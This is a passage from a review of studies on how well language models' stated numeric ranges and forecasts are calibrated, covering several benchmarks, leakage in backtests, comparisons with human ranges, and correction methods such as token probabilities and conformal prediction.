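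Michael and colleagues put 808 such questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, but the true average was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated probabilities were too low, averaging 80.5% when the true average was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the *hard-easy effect*. Stated confidence rises too little as questions get easier, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

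The models differed greatly:

| Model | Average stated probability | Average true probability | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | Answers with strong signs of knowing the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 0.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.19 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 | 71% |
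| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 | 72% |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and all six models in the table came within 4 points of that. They differed mainly in how well they judged their chances. The fourth column shows how much overconfidence grows for each point by which the question gets harder. The value is 0 if the stated probability falls by as much as the question gets harder, and 1 if it doesn't change at all. Haiku 3 came very close to 1, stating about the same confidence whether it had to be right to within a year or within twenty.

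Models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models stated an average probability of 53.5%, against a true 54.2%, while the chat models stated 66.5% against a true 52.8%. The reasoning models' averages were close partly because their errors cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, had an average error of only 4 points, but its overconfidence rose by a third of a point for each point of difficulty.

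Some of the best results may come from memory. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the explanations that accompanied the answers for specific values from the life tables. It found strong signs of them in most answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A model that knows the tables can calculate the right probability, so its result is weak evidence that it could judge its uncertainty where no such table exists. However, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was almost as well calibrated, with hardly any sign of having used the tables. The hard-easy effect remained among answers with no such signs, although there were only 35 to 45 of these each for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

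LifeEval's results are compatible with the low coverage in the other tests, because a model could be good at judging a range it is given and still bad at producing one. But no model was tested both ways on the same questions, so the difference might also come from the subject or the choice of models.

### The ranges people give

People show the same difference between judging ranges and producing them. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* lists findings that its theory of human judgment must explain, including that people are strongly overconfident in ranges they produce but show little or no overconfidence when they evaluate a range.

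The ranges people produce are about as unreliable as those in the tests of language models. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as how long a grey wolf lives or how much an elephant's brain weighs, and to give ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The ranges contained it about 30% to 35% of the time. When the researchers asked afterwards what percentage of the ranges were right, the average answer was 61.7%, which is below 90% but still much too high.

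People can also fail to widen their ranges when asked for a higher confidence level, as GPT-4o-mini did. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Those who had to be 90% sure gave ranges no wider than did those who had to be 75% or 50% sure.

One explanation is that people are not really answering the question. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern, argues that in ordinary conversation a useful range is a narrow one, even if it is often wrong, and that people carry this habit into experiments. In support of this, people's results change with how they are asked. In one study the essay describes, people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a range directly, but 57% of the time when they separately named a limit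 the truth was very likely to be above and a limit it was very likely to be below. The two requests are logically equivalent. Haran, in a dissertation on human judgment, found that people did better still when they divided 100% of probability among intervals covering every possible value. Renda and colleagues asked for similar distributions, which is another reason to suspect that the form of the request contributed to their milder results.

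Expertise seems to affect people's ranges and models' ranges differently. *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, compared information technology professionals with students. On their own subject, experts gave ranges that were better centred but also narrower, so their hit rate was unchanged. In Hobor and colleagues' test, by contrast, the more capable models had clearly higher hit rates.

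These results don't show whether people or models give better ranges, because people and models answered different questions. The closest thing to a direct comparison uses yes/no questions rather than ranges. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and five models reasoning problems from the same generated set and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, although the better ones were about as accurate as the people. People and models differed most on the questions where they were least sure. People who put their chances at 50% were right slightly more often than that, while the models' overconfidence mostly grew as their stated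 confidence fell.

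## Language models' ranges for outcomes not yet known

A model can't have memorised a number that didn't exist when its training ended, so later outcomes test its ranges more cleanly than known quantities do. The best design is to ask about the future, store the forecasts and wait. That can take months or years (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*), so most researchers *backtest* instead. They ask about events that happened before the test but after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date when its developer says its training data ends.

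### How answers leak into a backtest

Stated knowledge cutoffs are only approximate. Developers publish them to show users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and data collected later, such as users' ratings of answers, can add newer facts. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November, though it may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which period their knowledge comes from.

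Web search is a bigger problem. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and used search engines' date filters to look for pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since publication. Others were old articles with new headlines in the sidebar, such as a 2016 article with a link about a missile launch in December 2023.

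On 93 yes/no questions where Google had returned a page with the answer, a model's average squared error was 0.24 when it was given pages that didn't leak the answer, about the same as answering 50% every time. The error was 0.11 when the model was given the pages that leaked the most.

Filtering the results again helps, but a model that reads many pages can still see a leak even when the rate per page is low. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of the search results that passed a date filter still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks were independent, a model that read 50 such results would have an even chance of seeing at least one, although many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to the question.

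The wording of a question can also contain a clue to its answer. If a tester asks in December how long a strike that began in September lasted, the strike must have ended, so the answer is at most about 100 days. Paleka and colleagues found similar clues in several sets of yes/no questions. They also warn that questions written from later news reports favour events that made the news. For numeric questions, this could put the model at a disadvantage, since figures often make the news because they are surprising, and even an accurate forecaster will miss such figures more often than usual.

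Leaked answers normally raise coverage. If a share s of the answers leak and the model's ranges contain all of them, then

observed coverage = s + (1 − s) × coverage on real forecasts.

If a tenth of the answers leaked and the model's ranges contained all of them, an observed coverage of 80% would mean only 77.8% coverage on the rest. Leaks can therefore make poor coverage look acceptable, but they can't easily explain why a model's coverage is too low.

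### News questions at the 90% level

Qin and Andriushchenko used an automated pipeline to turn news articles into the 1,000 questions of QuantSightBench, about a quarter of them on business, finance and technology. The answers date from September 2025 to January 2026, and every model had a stated cutoff before September 2025. In the main test, the models had to give a 90% prediction interval for each answer. They could search a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles, so no page could change after publication.

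None of the eleven models reached 90%:

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

The table leaves out three models. Chance can't explain these results. Even for Gemini, the shortfall would be statistically significant unless the 1,000 questions were so closely related that they amounted to only about 20 independent ones. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

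Some of the questions may not have been forecasts. Two of the three QuantSightBench questions in the first section's scoring example are about facts that were public before September 2025. Rich countries agreed to the climate finance target in November 2024, and the Air India crash happened in June 2025, with the death toll largely settled that summer. If many questions are like these, coverage on real forecasts was probably even lower than the table shows. But the questions come from later news articles, so a preference for surprising figures may have lowered coverage, as may errors in the automatically extracted answers. It would take many such cases to explain a miss rate at least twice the stated 10%.

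Coverage fell as the quantities grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the truth more than 80% of the time. For answers above 100,000, most models' coverage was below 65%, and several models' was below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models struggle to judge the scale of large quantities. Part of the pattern may come from sorting the questions by their true answers, which no forecaster knows in advance. Suppose a forecaster gives the same temperature range every day, and it contains the truth on 90% of days. All of the misses will be on unusually hot or cold days, so coverage on those days will be far below 90%. The effect is probably smaller here, because a reader can usually tell from the question whether the answer is a handful or several million.

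The number of searches a model makes is a better warning sign, because users can see it before the outcome is known. Across all models, coverage was about 86% when the model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Models search more when a question is hard, so the extra searches probably didn't cause the misses. But the models evidently didn't widen their ranges enough on the questions that were hard for them.

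Every model's ranges tended to be wider when its error was larger. This link is less impressive because the way Qin and Andriushchenko calculate width and error can help produce it. They divide both by the true value, so a small true value makes both large. They also measure the error from the middle of the range, which is often far from the truth when the range is very wide. For example, the middle of a range from 10 to 1,000 is 505.

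### Treatment effects at the 80% level

Vivalt found much better coverage. The questions came from the public plans that economists file before running an experiment. One question was how much a set of offers in a shop would change the share of visitors who buy something. The models received the plan and had no access to search. They gave a mean and several percentiles for the result the study would report, and the 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% range.

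Vivalt started with 14,103 questions about 39 papers. Most had no matching number in the finished paper, and after further checks 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. All of the results first appeared in 2026, and each model faced only papers released after its stated cutoff:

| Models | Papers released from | Papers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 36 | 1,459 |
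| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 | February 2026 | 32 | 1,386 |
| GPT-6 Astra | May 2026 | 21 | 862 |

GPT-5.1's ranges contained 65.3% of the results, and the other five models' ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9%. Vivalt could reject 80% coverage only for GPT-5.1.

The test's failure to reject 80% is weak evidence that coverage is 80%, because questions about the same paper are not independent. At the correlation of 0.2 from the earlier example, GPT-6 Astra's 862 questions would amount to about 96 independent ones. The margin of error would then be about 8 percentage points, so a model whose ranges contained only 73% of results could easily have passed. The real margin may be larger, since three of the 21 papers supply 611 of the questions and Vivalt weights all papers equally, which puts much of the weight on papers with few questions each.

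When Vivalt sorted the ranges into five groups by width, the groups with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so the widths did carry information. A model could achieve this without insight into the economics. Small trials give noisier results than large ones, and a plan normally gives the number of participants, so a model can simply widen its range for small trials. Such ranges are still useful for predicting what a study will report, but less useful for estimating the treatment's true effect.

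The point forecasts were also better than simple alternatives. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021 (in squared standard deviations of the outcome), compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. So the models did more than center every range on a typical effect.

Leaks matter more here than in QuantSightBench, because they could make undercoverage look like correct coverage. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff was 30 April and the papers used to test it start in May, so the test lacks the gap that Paleka and colleagues recommend. Economists also tend to discuss results before a paper comes out. Vivalt excluded studies if any of their findings had already appeared in seminar abstracts, slides, an earlier report or the press. The models also had to say whether they remembered any results. They reported remembering some from the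 excluded studies, which confirms that the risk is real, but none from the 39 remaining papers. This check would miss results that a model had learned but did not recognise as memories.

The pattern of coverage doesn't suggest that leaks explain the good results. Claude Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, at least four months before any of the papers came out, and it was still among the five models for which Vivalt couldn't reject 80% coverage.

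Some plans included findings from a pilot study. These findings make the task easier, but they aren't leaks, since a real forecaster would have them too. The plan for a study of discrimination by nursing homes, for example, gave racial gaps of 11 to 20 percentage points from the pilot. When Vivalt excluded the papers with pilot findings, the models made slightly larger errors but still beat both simple forecasts. Vivalt does not report coverage for this check.

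### Machine-learning experiments at the 80% level

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest coverage of the three studies. It examines whether an AI agent's explanation of a planned experiment helps to predict the result. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a small prediction model's performance on a dataset and a planned change to the model, such as stronger regularization or more rounds of training. DeepSeek then forecast, with an 80% range, how much the change would improve or worsen the model's performance on held-out data. The researchers stored the forecasts before they looked at the outcomes.

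One part of the study used 24 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, with six experiments on each. The ranges contained between 45.8% and 53.5% of the outcomes, depending on the kind of explanation the model received. Coverage this low would be very unlikely for a system with true coverage of 80%, even if its ranges for the six experiments on a dataset always hit or missed together, leaving only 24 independent cases.

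DeepSeek predicted the effects of the changes no better than a forecaster who always predicted no effect. Its average error was 0.0837, compared with 0.0834 for that forecaster. A forecaster with so little information should give ranges about as wide as the spread of the outcomes. DeepSeek's ranges averaged 0.062 from end to end, or about 0.031 on each side of the middle, while half of the effects were larger than 0.024. One dataset, of Brazilian house prices, produced 37% of the total error, but it supplied only six of the 144 experiments, so it could account for at most 4 percentage points of the miss rate.

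Adding explanations made the ranges wider, but they did not contain more of the outcomes. With a structured summary of the explanation, the average width rose by 21%, while coverage went from 51.4% to 49.3%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This is a poor test of explanations, however, because 78 of the 144 summaries were empty after the program that extracted them found nothing usable in the agent's notes.

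Ning and colleagues later gave the full notes to a different model in the same family, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its coverage was 50.0% without a note and 58.3% with one. Coverage was 56.9% when the note came from another run of the same experiment that differed only in its random seed. The notes may therefore have helped by giving general information about the dataset and the change. Even with them, coverage was more than 20 points too low.

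A separate set of 120 experiments used six small learning problems that Ning and colleagues designed. With an explanation, the average range for one measure of error became more than nine times as wide, but coverage rose only from 48.8% to 51.3%.

Coverage on OpenML was even lower, at 24% to 31%, among experiments where performance changed by at least 0.01. This is partly because the experiments are grouped by their outcome, as with the large quantities in QuantSightBench. Ranges close to zero will contain most small changes and miss many large ones.

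DeepSeek V4 Pro also did well in a third part of the study, which used Tox21, a set of laboratory tests for toxic chemicals. Ning and colleagues chose changes to models that predict the test results, and DeepSeek forecast how the changes would affect three measures of performance. Its 80% ranges contained 79.9% to 82.6% of the outcomes for ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random active chemical above a random inactive one, and 70.8% to 75.0% for the other two measures. These figures come from 72 experiments covering 12 tests, so they are less certain than they look.

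### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different confidence levels, so their raw figures are hard to compare. A rough way to compare them is to divide the width of the ranges by the width they needed. If errors are normally distributed and centred on the middle of the range, a correct 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. A range with 76.0% coverage extends only 1.175, so it is 71% as wide as it should be.

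| Test | Model | Stated level | Coverage | Width as a share of what was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, with search | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 76% |
| News, with search | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73.6% | 68% |
| News, without search | GPT-5.1 | 90% | 76.0% | 71% |
| Treatment effects | GPT-5.1 | 80% | 65.3% | 73% |
| Treatment effects | Five others, including Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74.7% to 82.9% | 89% to 107% |
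| OpenML experiments | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 45.8% to 53.5% | 48% to 57% |
| Tox21 experiments, ROC AUC | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 79.9% to 82.6% | 100% to 106% |

The stated confidence level explains little of the disagreement. Ranges that are 70% as wide as they should be have about 75% coverage at the 90% level and 63% at the 80% level, so the shortfall is similar. Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of their models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three fell short at every level, though the gap was somewhat smaller at lower levels.

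GPT-5.1 is the best available control, because it took part in both of the larger studies. The table uses its news result without search and at high reasoning effort, which are the conditions closest to Vivalt's. On this scale, its ranges were about equally narrow in the two studies. That counts against the idea that detailed plans or a request for percentiles are enough to produce good ranges, since GPT-5.1 had both in Vivalt's study and still fell well short. (The match is partly luck. With 36 papers, the 65.3% could be several points off in either direction.)

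Newer models are a more promising explanation. In Vivalt's study, all six models answered the same kind of question in the same format, and GPT-5.1 was the least accurate and the only one whose ranges clearly contained the truth less often than claimed. QuantSightBench, which predates the three newest models in Vivalt's study, also found improvement from one generation to the next.

However, Claude Opus 4.6 was also in both studies, and its ranges on news questions were about as inadequate as GPT-5.1's. On treatment effects, they were at least 89% as wide as necessary. So being newer than GPT-5.1 didn't give Opus good ranges everywhere. Vivalt's test suited it better, perhaps because of the subject or because Opus could make better use of the plans. Opus also ran at maximum reasoning effort in that test, and effort made some difference for an earlier Opus model on the news questions.

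The strongest evidence that calibration depends on the subject comes from DeepSeek's results in *Predictive Credit*. At the same low reasoning effort, the model gave ranges of roughly the right width for ROC AUC on Tox21 but about half the right width on OpenML. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the pattern across that study, because the 120 experiments on small learning problems used high effort and still had coverage of only 49% to 62%.

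One plausible reason is that some quantities have a familiar scale. Most treatment effects in economics are a small fraction of a standard deviation, and modest changes to a model usually move ROC AUC by a few hundredths, so a forecaster who knows this can give a sensible range for almost any question about them. News questions have no such common scale. The OpenML measure compares a model's error with that of a naive guess, and large errors can push it far below zero. None of the studies tested this explanation directly. A direct test would give the same current models both news questions and treatment effects, with the same format, confidence level and effort.

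For now, good coverage on one subject is weak evidence of good coverage on another. Someone who had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro only on ROC AUC would have concluded that its 80% ranges were reliable, but on OpenML about half of them would have missed the true value.

### Numeric questions in forecasting tournaments

Tournaments avoid the leaks of a backtest because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest in which a team of the best AI bots competes with ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts the bots can't see. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On the 21 numeric questions that both teams answered, the bots averaged 3.47 points more per question than the professionals. A year earlier, they had averaged 23.2 points less. Metaculus cautions that these samples are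 small.

The summer contest had a similar overall result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question across all question types, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

These scores compare two teams on the same questions, so they don't measure how often either team's ranges contained the truth. Two teams could tie even if both gave overconfident ranges. The bot team also has an advantage over a single model, because Metaculus averages its members' probability distributions and, as in other ensembles, disagreement between members widens the result. The team's scores are therefore a poor guide to the coverage a user would get from one model.

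Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own in the spring contest, and the one with the highest average score used GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, although its lead over the next few was within the margin of error. Most of the contest's questions were not numeric. A model can evidently rank among the best forecasters of its generation and still give 80% ranges that contain the truth only about 65% of the time.

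## Ways of correcting the ranges language models state

Someone can try to get better ranges from a language model by changing the prompt, letting the model reason for longer or look things up, building the range from something other than the endpoints it states, or widening the range afterwards. A developer can also train the model differently. The table shows the effects of some of these changes. Its news questions come from Qin and Andriushchenko, and its rough estimates come from FermiEval, a test by Epstein and colleagues.

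| Change | Test | Model | Level | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the 90% target in the prompt | News | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 68.2% → 75.3% | 11.4 → 7.3 |
| Naming the 90% target in the prompt | News | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 67.0% → 73.6% | 10.7 → 7.0 |
| High instead of low reasoning effort | News | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 65.4% → 72.6% | 7.5 → 6.7 |
| High instead of low reasoning effort | News | GPT-5.1 | 90% | 77.1% → 76.0% | 7.4 → 7.4 |
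| Token probabilities | Estimates | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% → 85% | 27.9 → 33.3 |
| Token probabilities | Estimates | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% → 90% | 237.6 → 191.0 |
| Conformal correction | Estimates | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% → about 99% | 237.6 → 109.0 |

Lower scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row or between rows with the same test and level.

### Prompts, reasoning and search

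Naming the 90% target raised coverage by about 7 points for both models. If errors are normally distributed, GPT-5.4's gain is what widening its ranges by about 16% would produce, but reaching 90% from the same starting point would take ranges 65% wider. The interval score, where lower is better, fell by 36%. Under the same assumption, widening every range by 16% would lower it by only about 11%, so naming the target probably also prevented some very large misses.

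Another method is to ask for a higher confidence level than needed. When Qin and Andriushchenko raised the requested level from 80% to 95%, the interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 improved. The score penalizes a miss at least as heavily at 95% as at 90%, so the ranges these models gave when asked for 95% were probably better 90% ranges than those they gave when asked for 90%. The method won't work with every model, since Gemini 3 Pro's score got worse and GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FermiEval hardly changed with the level.

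More reasoning had mixed effects. On the news questions, Opus 4.5's coverage rose 7 points between low and high effort, which is probably more than chance would explain. Coverage rose 2 to 3 points for Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and fell 1 point for GPT-5.1. On the survey questions of Hobor and colleagues, effort had no significant effect on coverage, but more of it made GPT-5.2's estimates more accurate. Its median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, while Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%.

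Hobor and colleagues conclude that reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge. That would explain why Opus improved on one test but not the other. A model can estimate next quarter's silver deficit by reasoning from past figures, but it has little to reason from if it doesn't know how many Germans are extremely conscientious.

Search helped mainly where the sources contained useful information. On the news questions, background information generally improved coverage, and a search tool improved it further, mostly for weaker open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2. GPT-5.1's coverage was 74.6% with search, no better than the 76% to 78% with background information alone. In the small trial by Hobor and colleagues, search made the estimates of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro significantly worse. It roughly halved GPT-5.2's median error, but this was on only 32 questions and could be due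 to chance. Hobor and colleagues do not report coverage for ranges produced with search.

Relevant detail in the prompt may also help. Vivalt found that forecasts of treatment effects were more accurate when the study plans were longer, though studies with longer plans may simply have more predictable results.

### Ranges from token probabilities

A language model writes text in small pieces called *tokens* and computes a probability for each candidate token before picking one. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from these probabilities instead of asking for endpoints. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each FermiEval question with one whole number, the power of ten, and took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They rescaled these to total 100%, then added numbers to a set, from most to least likely, until their total probability exceeded the stated confidence level. The range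 runs from the smallest number in the set to the largest.

Suppose the model gives a 55% probability to 13 as the power of ten, 25% to 12, 12% to 14 and 5% to 3. The first three total 92%, so the 90% range is 10^12 to 10^14. A 95% range must also include 10^3, so it runs from 10^3 to 10^14 and includes everything in between.

This method raised coverage at every level, but the 99% ranges still missed ten times as often as they should have. At the 90% level, the interval score got worse even though many more ranges contained the answer, so either the ranges became much wider or the remaining misses became much larger. This may have happened because the method stretches a range to reach one outlying number, as in the example. The method may also fail on very small quantities, because a negative power of ten starts with a minus sign, which is usually a separate token.

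Using token probabilities requires no calibration questions, but the user needs access to the probabilities. Of the three companies whose models Epstein and colleagues tested, only OpenAI provided enough access. The method suits models that answer immediately, because if a model reasons first, the probabilities of its final answer largely reflect the conclusion it has already written. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, warn against treating token probabilities or stated confidence as a direct measure of a model's uncertainty, because comparisons between the two depend on how the tester measures them.

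*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains a small predictor on a model's internal states to estimate the quantiles of the answers the model would give if sampled many times. This avoids repeated sampling but requires access to those states. The predictor learns from the model's answers rather than the true values, so if the answers vary too little, its ranges will also be too narrow.

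### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues suggest why coverage barely rises with the confidence level requested. They suppose that the evidence available to a model implies a distribution F for the answer, but that in each query the model uses only a slice of F, containing a share β of the probability, and treats it as the whole distribution. The slice starts at a random point, so it may lie low in F in one query and high in the next. They call this a *perception tunnel*.

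The model then gives the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the slice, and this range holds

β × (1 − α)

of F's probability. If F is right, this is also the coverage. With β = 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. GPT-4o-mini's measured coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, a reasonable match given standard errors of about 2 points.

The hypothesis implies a remedy. The user asks the same question many times, then takes the α/2 quantile of all the lower ends and the 1 − α/2 quantile of all the upper ends. Suppose β is 0.5 and the prompt asks for 90%. The slice can start anywhere between F's 0th and 50th percentiles, and the lower end of the range is 2.5 percentiles above the start. The lower ends are therefore spread evenly from the 2.5th percentile to the 52.5th, and 5% of them lie below

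2.5 + 0.05 × 50 = 5,

which is exactly F's 5th percentile. The same calculation puts the upper end at the 95th. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any β, so the user doesn't need to know how narrow the tunnel is. Averaging the ends would not work. In this example it would give a range from roughly the 27th percentile to the 73rd, which holds only about 45% of the probability.

The remedy needs more queries at high confidence levels. With 20 queries, using the most extreme ends gives about 90% coverage at the 90% level in this example, but only about 95% at the 99% level. Epstein and colleagues report no experiment with the remedy, and their proof assumes a continuous quantity, whereas FermiEval uses whole powers of ten.

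Asking for 50% ranges would test the hypothesis. With β = 0.65, it predicts coverage of about 33%, whereas coverage should stay near 60% if the percentage in the prompt has no effect. Repeating the 90% questions would be another test. If the hypothesis is right, the model's next range should contain the truth for more than a quarter of the questions it missed. If it misses the same questions every time, F itself is wrong, and asking again won't help.

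In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models to estimate the coefficients of small regressions, such as how much a house's price rises with its size when its other features stay the same, and to give a standard deviation for each estimate. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased prompts and models from two companies. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

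This is strong evidence against averaging, but weaker evidence against the tunnel. With β = 0.65 and a normal F, the centre of the slice would move by only about a quarter of F's standard deviation, so errors would still correlate at roughly 0.94. The lower end of a 90% range would vary much more, from 0.3 to 1.8 standard deviations below F's centre. Correlations near 0.99 are harder to reconcile with the tunnel hypothesis, because they would require β to be about 0.86, and 90% ranges would then contain the truth about 77% of the time, well above what FermiEval found. If errors on estimation questions are that similar, most of the undercoverage must come from mistakes that all the answers share.

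Zou and Liu found that the models tended to make the same mistake, giving each feature's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other features held fixed. Much of this evidence comes from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because Claude Opus 4.7 gave only three answers per problem.

Combining repeated answers can produce too narrow a range if the user treats the answers as independent. The standard formula for combining K independent estimates divides their standard deviation by √K. Suppose 20 answers each have a standard deviation of 10, and all are 8 too high. A 90% range from one answer extends 16 to each side and contains the truth. The combined standard deviation is 2.2, so the combined 90% range extends less than 4 to each side and misses the truth. Zou and Liu recommend adding the variance between answers to the average variance within them, which never makes the combined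 range narrower than that of a typical answer.

They also tried keeping the models' estimates but using the regression data, instead of the stated standard deviations, to set how much weight those estimates received. In one test, this cut the loss of accuracy from misleading estimates about four-fold. However, it made coverage worse with 20 rows of data, where the 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, compared with 60% to 81% when the stated standard deviations were used.

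### Training on a score

Qin and Andriushchenko suggest training models with their logarithmic interval score as the reward, since it is a proper score. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment with a language model in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, but they train the spread of the model's sampled answers, not the ranges it states. They sample the model many times on the same question and use the resulting numbers as its distribution.

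A common reward for numeric answers is based on each answer's squared error, which pushes all the answers towards a single value. Park and colleagues instead reward the whole set of K answers with

−(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between answers),

where the second average runs over all K² pairs, including each answer paired with itself. This is the negative of a proper score called the *continuous ranked probability score*. Each answer then earns the amount by which it improves the reward of the set.

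Suppose the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. The reward for the set is −2 + 1.11 = −0.89. Without the 8 it would be −1.25, so the 8 adds 0.36. The 4 also adds 0.36, but the 3 adds only 0.11 because the set already has another answer below 5. Under squared error, the 8 would score by far the worst of the three.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict properties of computer code and molecules, then measured the coverage of 90% intervals from its sampled answers on five datasets. After this training, coverage differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 after training on squared error. Coverage can't exceed 90% by more than 10 points, so the two larger errors must come mostly from intervals that contained the truth too rarely. These figures include a correction that rescales the spread of the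 answers, but rescaling does little when the answers are nearly identical.

The result may not carry over to other subjects, because the test cases came from the same kinds of task as the training cases, and the two code tasks had about 6,000 training examples each. Park and colleagues also trained a version with quantile penalties, which make up the interval score, but its predictions were less accurate than those of the version trained on squared error.

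*Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses a reward that combines an interval score with separate terms for coverage and excess width, but its model works on data tables.

Results from yes/no forecasts suggest that training on a proper score does not guarantee good calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained on such a score had a lower calibration error than the original model on 965 new questions. But Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that reinforcement learning on proper scores makes calibration worse in practice. Anyone who trains a model on interval scores should therefore measure its coverage too.

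### Conformal correction of stated ranges

Conformal prediction can also correct stated ranges if the calibration questions are exchangeable with the new ones. Epstein and colleagues used the score from conformalized quantile regression, measured in powers of ten. This score is positive only when a range misses the true answer.

Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for 19 calibration questions, and the sorted scores are

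−2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 15.

Twelve of the ranges (63%) contain the answer, which matches GPT-4o-mini's coverage. The 18th smallest score is 6, so the method extends every range by six powers of ten at each end. A range of 10^12 to 10^14 pennies becomes 10^6 to 10^20 pennies.

In the experiment, all three models had close to nominal coverage after the correction. Averaged over the models, the interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at the 95% level and 59.4% at the 99% level. (The abstract gives 54% for the last figure, which matches the fall for GPT-4o-mini alone.)

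The corrected ranges are not necessarily useful. When coverage equals the nominal level, a share α of the ranges miss, which cancels the α in the score's multiplier of 2/α, so

average score = average width + 2 × average distance of a miss.

GPT-4o-mini's corrected score at the 90% level was 20.8. Either its ranges were at least 6.9 powers of ten wide on average, or its misses were at least that far off. At the 99% level, the same calculation gives 36 powers of ten. If all 500 questions in the training set were used for calibration, the 99% margin is the fifth-largest score, so a few questions with very large answers could determine the width of every range.

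Hobor and colleagues multiply the width instead of adding to it, since their questions include both percentages and salaries. Their score is the distance between the truth and the point estimate, divided by the width of the stated range. If q is the conformal cutoff for these scores, the corrected range is

estimate ± q × stated width.

Suppose a model estimates 40% with a range of 37% to 43%, and q is 3. The corrected range extends three times the stated width of 6 points, or 18 points, on each side of the estimate. It runs from 22% to 58% and is six times as wide as the original. Hobor and colleagues found that q was typically between 2 and 5 and describe this as widening the ranges two to five times, but their formula widens them four to ten times.

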